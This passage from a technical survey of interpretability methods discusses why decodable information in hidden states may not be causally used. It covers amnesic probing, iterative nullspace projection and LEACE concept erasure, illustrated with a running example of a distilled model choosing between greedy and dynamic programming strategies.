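The same directions did matter one step earlier. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight of them from the vectors that determine attention, the weight on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78. They report no comparison with removing a matching set of random directions, so some of the drop may come simply from disturbing the vectors. Still, a claim that a direction is unused should specify which part of the network ignores it, since another part may depend on it.

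Information can also pass through every reader and leave the answer unchanged. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example with two possible answers. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the hidden state equal $Z$, and let the model's scores for the answers be

$$S = (0,\ Z-2).$$

The scores are $(0,-2)$ when $Z=0$ and $(0,-1)$ when $Z=1$, so the model always gives the first answer. A probe on the hidden state gives the correct answer on every input the model gets wrong, but the second score contains the same information. The coin student could behave this way too. Moving its state towards the dynamic programming cluster might raise the probability of starting a table from 5% to 30%, while taking the largest coin remains the more likely first step. An experimenter who records only the most probable solution would find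 no effect, but measuring probabilities or sampling many solutions would reveal the change.

### The information is left over from the text

Hidden states encode many properties of the text a model has read, including some that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector. They trained one group of encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. They trained a second group on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense. For one type of encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% when the encoder had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.93% when it had been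 trained on mixed pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of that accuracy came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, the scores dropped to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a further test, the encoders had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was noise for the task. Encoders with smaller hidden states retained less of it, which suggests that spare capacity allows encoders to retain irrelevant properties. A student's state contains several thousand numbers, so it has plenty of room for such properties.

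Probes can decode some properties even from untrained networks. Liang and colleagues also probed for a property of the whole sketch, whether its constraints leave the shapes free to move, fix them exactly or over-determine them. Probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on networks of the same design with random weights, so most of that performance did not depend on what the models had learned. Pretraining made a larger difference for relations between two shapes, where probes scored 0.678 to 0.720 on the pretrained models and 0.475 to 0.546 on the random networks. A randomly initialised copy of the student would provide the same kind of baseline for a strategy probe.

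A probe can also pick up what the text states rather than what the model has worked out. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a task in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and then describes changes to them. Probes recovered the initial contents with accuracies of 0.54 to 0.87 but the current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29, so the hidden states mainly reflected what the text had declared. A strategy probe has the same weakness, because when the coin student labels a greedy solution as dynamic programming, its hidden states can still encode the announced strategy.

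Surface features of the input do not explain every such result. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined class information outside the part of the hidden state from which the model reads its answer. After the study removed measured acoustic cues such as loudness, a decoder still scored between 0.347 and 0.752, while guessing would score 0.25.

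### The information no longer reaches the answer

A hidden state can affect the answer only through later computations, so information that appears too late can go unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* illustrates this with a 12-layer vision transformer fine-tuned to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The model represents each square patch of the image by a token and predicts the count from an added summary token, CLS. The researchers replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with the state from another image and checked whether the predicted count changed.

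One of their tests used two images with the same object in the same place, one of which also contained a second object. Transplanting the shared object's state from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the predicted count from one to two in the middle layers, even though the visible contents stayed the same. In the final layers the transplant had no effect, although probes there recovered the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy. Probes also recovered the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the prediction only in the last layers. The same patterns held across 20 pairs of images.

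They suggest that attention moves count information from the object tokens into CLS over the middle layers. Replacing CLS early would then have little effect because the object tokens keep adding to it, and replacing an object token late would have none because CLS no longer draws on it. Part of the final-layer result follows from the network's design. Nothing moves between tokens after the last attention step, so an object token cannot influence a classifier that reads only CLS, however well it encodes the count.

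Language models have a similar constraint. In a student with 28 layers, later positions can use the state that leaves layer $\ell$ only through attention in layers $\ell+1$ to 28. That leaves 14 attention layers for a state from layer 14, one for a state from layer 27 and none for a state from layer 28. A last-layer state can affect the rest of the solution only through its influence on the next token.

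Suppose the coin student has written "so the next coin" and will continue with "is" under either strategy. Even if its last-layer state lies deep inside the greedy cluster, moving it to the dynamic programming cluster would change nothing as long as the student still writes "is". The clusters of the eight specialist students came from the last layer, so even a perfect separation by strategy there would be unlikely to affect the reasoning that follows.

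### Readable before it is effective

A representation may become readable early in training but influence the output only later, or never. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The study covered four kinds of task and six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answer scores became informative much more slowly; for the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the whole of training.

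Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured the change in the correct answer's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong answer. Edits of the same size in random directions served as the control. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random edits. Four combinations, all from the first 2,000 steps, showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. The only significant effect in the right direction appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

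The data do not show that the representations ever become causal, although the paper's subtitle says they become readable "before they become causal". Steering was no more reliable at the end of training than in the middle. If the random effects are roughly normal, chance would put about two of the 48 results outside the band, so the one positive result means little. The four negative results are harder to attribute to chance because all four are among the 12 earliest combinations.

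The null results may also depend on the size of the edit. At unit strength, the probe direction never changed the answer score by more than 0.016, while random edits typically changed it by 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. The test could therefore have missed small effects in those models. Xun reports that stronger edits did not help, which is evidence against this explanation within the range of strengths tested.

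Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained a very different result from the same family of models. Their prompts pair six entities with six tasks, add distracting words and ask for the task of one entity. When the model gave the wrong task, they added a vector half as long as the hidden state itself, pointing from the task it had chosen towards the correct one. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, this repaired the following numbers of errors:

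| Training step | Errors | Repaired by edit towards correct task | Repaired by random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (2.8%) | 5 (1.5%) |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80.2%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (88.9%) | 21 (7.7%) |

Model size alone does not explain the contrast, because both studies tested the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the end of training. Xun found no reliable effect, while Ravulapalli and Chadha repaired 159 of 182 errors. They scaled their edits to the length of the hidden state, used a different task, and pointed each edit from one specific answer to another. Any of these choices could explain the different results. The point at which a representation "becomes effective" therefore depends heavily on the intervention. Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits also used knowledge of the correct answer, so they show only that later layers respond to a push along these directions,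 not that the unedited model's own states supply one.

### The probe reads a correlate of what the model uses

A probe may detect one property while the model uses another that usually accompanies it, as happens with dataset and format confounds. Suppose one component of the coin student's hidden state, $m$, encodes whether the solution looks like a table, and another, $p$, encodes the procedure the student is following. If the two agree in 95% of solutions, a probe that reads only $m$ predicts the procedure with 95% accuracy. Flipping $m$ would reverse the probe's prediction without affecting the next calculation, which depends on $p$.

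Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two kinds of property inside a single probe. Their model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively, and their probe distinguished true statements from false ones at layer 20. To divide the hidden state into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

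$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its activation, and $w$ is the probe's direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to $f_i$. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

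They then removed groups of features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%, while removing random features still changed only 1.0%.

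Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did depend on it. Ranking features by their alignment with the probe ignores how active each feature is. A feature with $w^\top d_i = 5$ and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the probe's score, while one with $w^\top d_i = 1$ and an activation of 3 adds 3. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the score, which takes activation into account, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. The study is therefore better evidence that a probe's weights can mislead than that probes track the wrong property. An experimenter using a strategy probe should not assume that the student uses the features with the largest weights.

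### Which explanations fit a student's strategies

Written solutions usually reveal their strategy early. Once a model solving a coin problem has written "let $f(a)$ be the fewest coins that make $a$", every later position can attend to that line, so the model can look up the next step in the text without using the direction that a probe finds. The most likely explanation for an unused strategy cluster is therefore that it is a byproduct of the text already written. Recording the hidden state too late is also a likely explanation, especially in studies of the last layer.

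When a model samples two solutions to the same problem, their hidden states are identical until the texts diverge. These shared states can set the odds of each strategy, but they cannot explain why the two solutions used different ones. The model may still use the differences in hidden states after the divergence to execute the strategy. To test whether a representation selects the strategy, an experimenter has to edit the state before the divergence and measure how the odds change.

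A probe may well also be decoding a correlate of the strategy rather than the strategy itself. If all the teacher's dynamic programming solutions contain tables, the training data doesn't require the student to represent the procedure separately from the table.

A lag in training is harder to judge. The Pythia studies follow models through pretraining, whereas a student starts from a pretrained model that may already represent strategies, as Altabaa and Lafferty's base model did. Distillation could teach later layers to rely on that representation, or it could change them little. Applying the same intervention before and after distillation would distinguish these cases. A direction that no later layer reads seems least likely in the middle of the network, because many components there could read it.

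### Weak decodability does not show absence of use

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the student ignores a strategy. In the counting models, probes recovered little about the total count from object tokens in the middle layers, yet transplanting those tokens changed the prediction. The tokens did not carry an exact count. In one test, transplanting a token from a four-object image into a one-object image raised the predicted count to two at some layers, but adding the tokens of two more objects never raised it to four. Each token seems to have contributed partial evidence that the model combined elsewhere, so a probe restricted to one token could not recover the total.

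A linear probe can also fail because the model encodes the information in a form that is not linear. Suppose the student represents dynamic programming by two binary features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that differ, and greedy by two that agree. The four possible states are then the corners of a square with opposite corners sharing a label, which no straight line can separate. But a feed-forward layer needs only two units to compute

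$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

which is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they agree. Later layers could then use the strategy even though a linear probe on the original state had missed it.

In Ravulapalli and Chadha's trials with the 1.4-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, the probe identified the correct task on only 74 of 321 errors, or 23%, compared with 17% for picking one of the six tasks at random. In a separate set of trials at that step, edits using directions built from a probe's weights repaired 80% of errors when the experimenters supplied the correct task as the target. A search for causally used strategy representations should therefore include layers and positions where probes do poorly.

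## Amnesic probing: removing strategy information and watching the output

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it from the hidden state and letting the model carry on. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made this into a general method. They divide a model into an encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a hidden state $h$, and the remaining layers $c$, which turn $h$ into an output. Writing $h^{\neg Z}$ for the state without the property $Z$, they compare

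$$c(h) \quad\text{with}\quad c(h^{\neg Z}).$$

If the layers above the edit rely on the property $Z$, they should do worse without it. If their performance hardly changes, $Z$ contributes little to how they solve the task. Either result applies only to those layers, since earlier layers may already have used $Z$.

The deletion follows directions that a probe has found, so the method can't test a strategy representation that linear probes miss.

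### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues deleted properties with iterative nullspace projection. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced it to keep attributes such as gender out of a classifier's decisions. Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ separates the coin student's greedy states from its dynamic programming states. The probe depends on $h$ only through $w^\top h$, so deleting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ makes it useless:

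$$P_w = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}, \qquad h' = P_w h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_w$ projects each state onto the null space of $w$. Among all vectors that the probe scores as zero, $h'$ is the closest to $h$.

For example, let $w = (3,4,0)$ and $h = (2,1,5)$. Then $w^\top h = 10$ and $w^\top w = 25$, so

$$h' = (2,1,5) - 0.4\,(3,4,0) = (0.8,\,-0.6,\,5).$$

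The new score is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. Every other state's score also becomes 0, so the probe now gives the same answer for all of them.

One projection is rarely enough. If the third coordinate also tends to be higher for dynamic programming, a new probe trained on the projected states can learn $w_2 = (0,0,1)$ and separate the strategies again. Projecting out $w_2$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The experimenter keeps training probes and projecting until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a probe came within one percentage point of that accuracy on separate data. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't undo earlier ones. Each round removes one dimension when there are two labels, and can remove up to $k$ when there are $k$ labels.

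Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender information from the vectors of words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A language model's feed-forward layers are also non-linear, so they may be able to read strategy information that no linear probe can detect.

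### The experiments on BERT

The original experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They used BERT, a model from 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides and doesn't write solutions. Elazar and colleagues removed six grammatical and semantic properties from its final hidden states, one at a time, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main runs BERT could see that word in its input, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions:

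| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
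| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Probes identified phrase starts much more accurately than guessing the most common label, which is correct for only 59.25% of words, but removing this property did not hurt performance. For named-entity type, probes only slightly beat the most common label (93.53% against 86.09%), yet removing it lowered performance by almost 11 points. Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of 8.5 between probe accuracy and importance, with a p-value of 0.871. The 8.5 must be a percentage, because correlations can't exceed 1 and the table's six rows give a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.09. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since with six properties even a value of 0.8 would miss the usual 5% significance threshold, so the contrast between phrase starts and named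 entities is more informative.

A newer study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, finds a similar mismatch without removing any information. It measured how strongly the next-token loss responds to small changes within a probe's directions, compared with the same number of random directions. During the training of two Pythia models, probe performance usually kept rising, while for several properties this sensitivity peaked early and then declined. Sensitivity to small changes differs from the effect of complete removal, but neither can be inferred from probe accuracy.

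For a study of strategies, the kinds of errors BERT made are more useful than its average accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT wrongly predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. Information about word class should help BERT avoid these errors, so the pattern supports causal use better than a general loss of accuracy would.

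### Random directions and restored labels

Any edit can harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the 264 directions that encoded the coarse part of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions reduced it to 89.65%. Most of the loss from the targeted removal therefore came from which directions they removed. For phrase boundaries, random removal did slightly more harm than targeted removal, so there was no evidence that the final prediction layer used phrase-boundary information.

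Deleting the same number of directions can change a hidden state by different amounts. In a student with 3,584-dimensional hidden states, a random direction carries on average $1/3584$ of a state's squared length. If the strategy direction carries 2%, deleting it removes as much squared length as deleting about 72 random directions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this problem in a vision model with control edits that match the real edit's size and position. A strategy experiment needs one control that deletes the same number of directions and another that changes the state by the same amount.

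In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted property by appending a short vector for the correct label to each edited state and training the prediction layer to use it. If the removal deleted only that property, performance should recover. The extra label and training raised even the intact model's accuracy by three to four points from the original 94%, so full recovery would mean about 97% or 98%. Accuracy came close to this for four properties but reached only 73.78% for grammatical relations, so removing that property must have destroyed other information as well.

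### When a drop is only damage

A removal can pass both controls even if it deleted the wrong information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on correlated features even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

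Suppose the coin student's state has two coordinates. The first, $m$, is positive when the remaining amount is large and negative when it is small. The second, $p$, is positive for dynamic programming and negative for greedy. Consider four states:

| Strategy | State $(m,p)$ | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dynamic programming | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
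| Greedy | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Greedy | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The boundary $p=0$ separates the strategies perfectly, but it passes within a distance of 1 of two states. The boundary $m+p=0$ stays $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ away from all four, so a max-margin probe learns it, even though $m$ is unrelated to the strategy across the four states. Removing the component along $w=(1,1)$ gives the last column. A later layer that uses only the sign of $m$ then receives zero for two of the four states. Its performance drops, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had used the strategy.

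A new probe would still classify three of the four states correctly, so there would be a second round. In two dimensions, that round would delete everything that remained.

Kumar and colleagues tested the same failure on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained classifiers on examples where the unwanted property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed the property with iterative nullspace projection. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On an artificial task, a classifier that had not depended on sentence length began to depend on it after a few projections, because the projection had mixed length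 features with the task features.

Removing random directions is a poor control here because they aren't especially likely to affect the correlated feature. Restoring the strategy label works better. In the four-state example, knowing the strategy wouldn't tell the student whether the remaining amount is large, so performance wouldn't recover, which would reveal the mistake. But this control gets weaker as the correlation gets stronger. If amount and strategy agreed in 90% of solutions, retrained layers could infer the amount from the restored strategy and be right 90% of the time.

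Balancing the data also helps, but it isn't a guarantee. With negation and contradiction uncorrelated, accuracy on the contradiction task did not collapse to chance, but accuracy on the artificial task collapsed even with balanced data. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest training each round's probe on examples from a single class of the main task. For the coin student, each probe could see only states with the same coins and the same remaining amount, so that neither could be used to predict the strategy. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running the removal on a model known not to use the property. If that model's performance drops too, the student's drop isn't evidence that it uses the strategy information.

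The number of projections causes a separate kind of damage. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. In the runs with hidden words, the procedure called for removing 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than there are dimensions, and targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. They needed 765 directions for fine part of speech, compared with 585 in the original. Random removal then left lower accuracy than targeted removal (4.86% against 14.6%), reversing the original result. The result for coarse part of speech held up, with accuracy of 72.95% after targeted removal and 90.21% after random removal.

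Later methods such as mean projection and LEACE need far fewer directions, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection disturbed the rest of a word-vector space less. The problem should be milder with only two strategies. Phrase boundaries, which also have two labels, took 22 and 36 directions to remove, and 36 is only 1% of the dimensions in a 3,584-dimensional state. Correlated features are a bigger risk in a strategy experiment.

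### When no drop is redundancy

A removal can also have little effect because the rest of the model compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. Later layers changed their contributions in response, and at the middle layers these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred answer. A small total effect therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant in the intact model.

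Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they removed single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

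They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step that divides a hidden state by its size. Removing a component often shrinks the state, and dividing by a smaller number then enlarges what remains. Projection can have the same effect, because it can only shorten a state or leave its length unchanged. In the numerical example above, the length falls from 5.48 to 5.10, and dividing by length would enlarge the remaining coordinates by about 7%.

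Removing components together can expose redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads write the name. Removing them changes the model's preference for it by only 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They look for such backups by measuring how much more a component matters once the main ones are removed.

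The word "backup" suggests that these components switch on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them were active all along. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a true-or-false signal inside four models, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line,

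$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

in 68 of 81 cases. Where $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component pushes against the signal in the normal model, and weakening the signal weakens the push. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report a related pattern in ordinary text, with no removal at all. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and it reverses more when the previous layer wrote more.

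Compensation makes the removed part look less important than it was, whether the compensation is new or was there before. A backup that becomes active only after the removal calls for removing both parts together, while a part that was already counteracting the removed one calls for edits of several strengths.

Recovery also happens after amnesic probing, which removes directions from the entire state, whereas most of these experiments removed whole heads or layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Linear removal had left enough information for the later layers to rebuild the property. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a vector added to the hidden state similarly faded over the following layers.

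The number of directions removed also matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro, a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. Deleting one concept direction during the second pass left all 42 answers unchanged, while deleting ten left only 6 unchanged. Removing more directions also does more general damage, so the random controls must remove the same number. Running the strategy probe again on the layers above the edit is a check that takes less compute. If the probe succeeds there, the student has recovered the information, and an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the student uses it.

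### Removing a strategy from a student

A limited search found no published study that applies amnesic probing to whole-solution strategies in distilled students. The closest work concerns smaller units, such as the single arithmetic steps probed in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

Strategies also call for a different measure of success. Elazar and colleagues looked for a loss of accuracy, which makes sense for a property that helps BERT find the right word. A variable that selects between two adequate strategies may have no effect on accuracy at all. If the student uses dynamic programming in a share $q$ of its solutions, its accuracy is

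$$A = q\,a_D + (1-q)\,a_G,$$

where $a_D$ and $a_G$ are its accuracies with dynamic programming and with greedy. When the two are equal, $A$ stays the same whatever happens to $q$.

Removing strategy information should change how the student responds to cues. Suppose the teacher used dynamic programming for problems about stamps and greedy for problems about coins, always with values 1, 5 and 10, so that both strategies give correct answers. The student has learned this habit and uses dynamic programming in 90% of stamp problems and 10% of coin problems. If a strategy variable at the end of the problem carries this choice, removing it should bring the two percentages together. Accuracy should stay at, say, 95%, so an experimenter who recorded only final answers would miss the change.

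With values 1, 7 and 10 and the amount 14, greedy gives the wrong answer. If the removal lowers the share of solutions that use dynamic programming from 90% to 50%, accuracy on such problems falls from about 86% to 48%, even though the student carries out each strategy as well as before. The drop would come from the student choosing dynamic programming less often, and only the written solutions could distinguish this from the student carrying out the strategies less well.

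Kumar and colleagues' objection also applies to this design. A probe trained on these problems may detect only the word "stamp". Deleting that information would stop the student from following the cue, whether or not it has a strategy variable. The experimenter therefore needs several unrelated cues, such as the item named in one set of problems and the way the amount is written in another. If removing the directions found with the first cue also stops the student from responding to the second, the removed information is more general than a word.

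Projection to zero may also fail to be neutral. Suppose that along the probe's direction, dynamic programming states average 5 and greedy states average 1. The neutral value is then 3, and setting every state to 0 pushes them all past the greedy average. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a dynamic programming state receives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(3-0)}{1-5} = -1.5,$$

which moves it 25% further than a full switch to greedy would. The student might then use greedy everywhere. Its response to the cue would vanish as predicted, but the edit would have imposed a strategy when it was supposed to remove the information about one. Setting the component to the midpoint between the two averages avoids this.

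The student can also recover its choice of strategy from the prompt or the solution. If the experimenter edits only the last token of the problem, later positions can still attend to the word "stamps" and recompute the choice, or attend to solution text that already reveals the strategy. A test of selection should therefore edit every position from the cue up to the first line that reveals the strategy, at more than one layer. A test of execution has to continue the edit through the solution, and even then the student may carry on correctly by following the text it has already written.

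## Closed-form concept erasure and its limits

Iterative nullspace projection removes strategy information one linear probe at a time, and it may delete much else before the last probe fails. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces this iteration with a formula. It uses the means and covariances of labelled hidden states to calculate the smallest linear edit that leaves linear probes no better than guessing. When there are two strategies, the edit removes one direction.

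### Why equal means defeat linear probes

A constant predictor makes the same prediction for every hidden state. Belrose and colleagues prove that all classes have the same mean hidden state if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one for which the loss at an average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses. This includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

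Suppose a linear probe gives the coin student's state $h$ the score $w^\top h + b$. Its average score is then $w^\top\mu_D + b$ over the dynamic programming states and $w^\top\mu_G + b$ over the greedy states. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. If $\mu_D=\mu_G$, the two average scores are equal, and a predictor that always returns this score does at least as well as the probe.

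Now suppose the means differ. Under cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the share $p$ of dynamic programming solutions. Starting from that prediction, with $w=0$, the slope of the expected loss $L$ is

$$\nabla_w L = -p(1-p)(\mu_D-\mu_G).$$

This is not zero, so moving $w$ slightly towards $\mu_D-\mu_G$ lowers the loss and produces a probe that beats the constant predictor. The theorem also explains why Sahoo and colleagues' probe had to fall to chance once their regression gave every benchmark the same mean.

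The guarantee applies to loss and does not extend to accuracy. Suppose that along some direction four dynamic programming states lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four greedy states at −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are 0, so training with cross-entropy produces a constant predictor, but the rule "positive means dynamic programming" classifies six of the eight states correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can also show that a linear score is informative when the class means are equal.

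### The erasure formula

Let $\mu$ be the mean of all the hidden states and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The LEACE formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h-\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the state. The matrix $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ then whitens it, rescaling the space so that the states vary equally in every direction. (The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists.) $P$ keeps only the part of the whitened state that lies along differences between the class means, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Finally, the formula subtracts the result, which is the part of the state that varies with the strategy.

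For two strategies, write $\delta=\mu_D-\mu_G$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction measures how far the state lies towards dynamic programming, accounting for correlations between coordinates. The edit moves the state back by that amount, parallel to the line between the two means.

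Mean projection is a simpler relative, which takes no account of these correlations. For two classes, it deletes whatever lies along the difference between the means:

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top h}{\delta^\top\delta}\,\delta.$$

This also makes the class means equal, so the theorem applies. The two methods differ in how much else they remove, as a two-dimensional example from Belrose and colleagues shows. In a version for the coin student, the first coordinate is 1 when the remaining amount is large and −1 when it is small. The second coordinate is the first plus 1 for dynamic programming and the first minus 1 for greedy.

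| Strategy | State | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Greedy | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dynamic programming | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Greedy | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Here $\mu=(0,0)$, $\delta=(0,2)$ and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

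The fraction is $(h_2-h_1)/2$, so LEACE subtracts $h_2-h_1$ from the second coordinate and leaves $(h_1,h_1)$. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero. Both methods make the two strategies indistinguishable, but the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. A later layer that reads the amount from the second coordinate would still work after LEACE but would fail after mean projection.

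Iterative projection does worse on these four states. A max-margin probe learns the direction $(-1,1)$, and removing it leaves the states at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 in both coordinates, in the order of the table. A new probe can still classify three of the four correctly, so the method runs a second round, which deletes everything that remains.

With $k$ strategies, LEACE needs to remove at most $k-1$ directions. If $p_i$ is the share of strategy $i$ and $\mu_i$ its mean, then

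$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(\mu_i-\mu)=0,$$

so the last deviation from the overall mean follows from the others. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class. The choice of method also changed where BERT seemed to use the information. Erasing one layer at a time did the most harm at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with iterative projection.

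LEACE moves both class means to the overall mean, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of a plain projection. In a strategy experiment, however, the overall mean is neutral only if the sample is balanced. In the earlier example with averages of 5 and 1, a sample with 90% dynamic programming has an overall mean of 4.6 instead of the neutral 3, so the erasure would push most greedy states close to the dynamic programming average.

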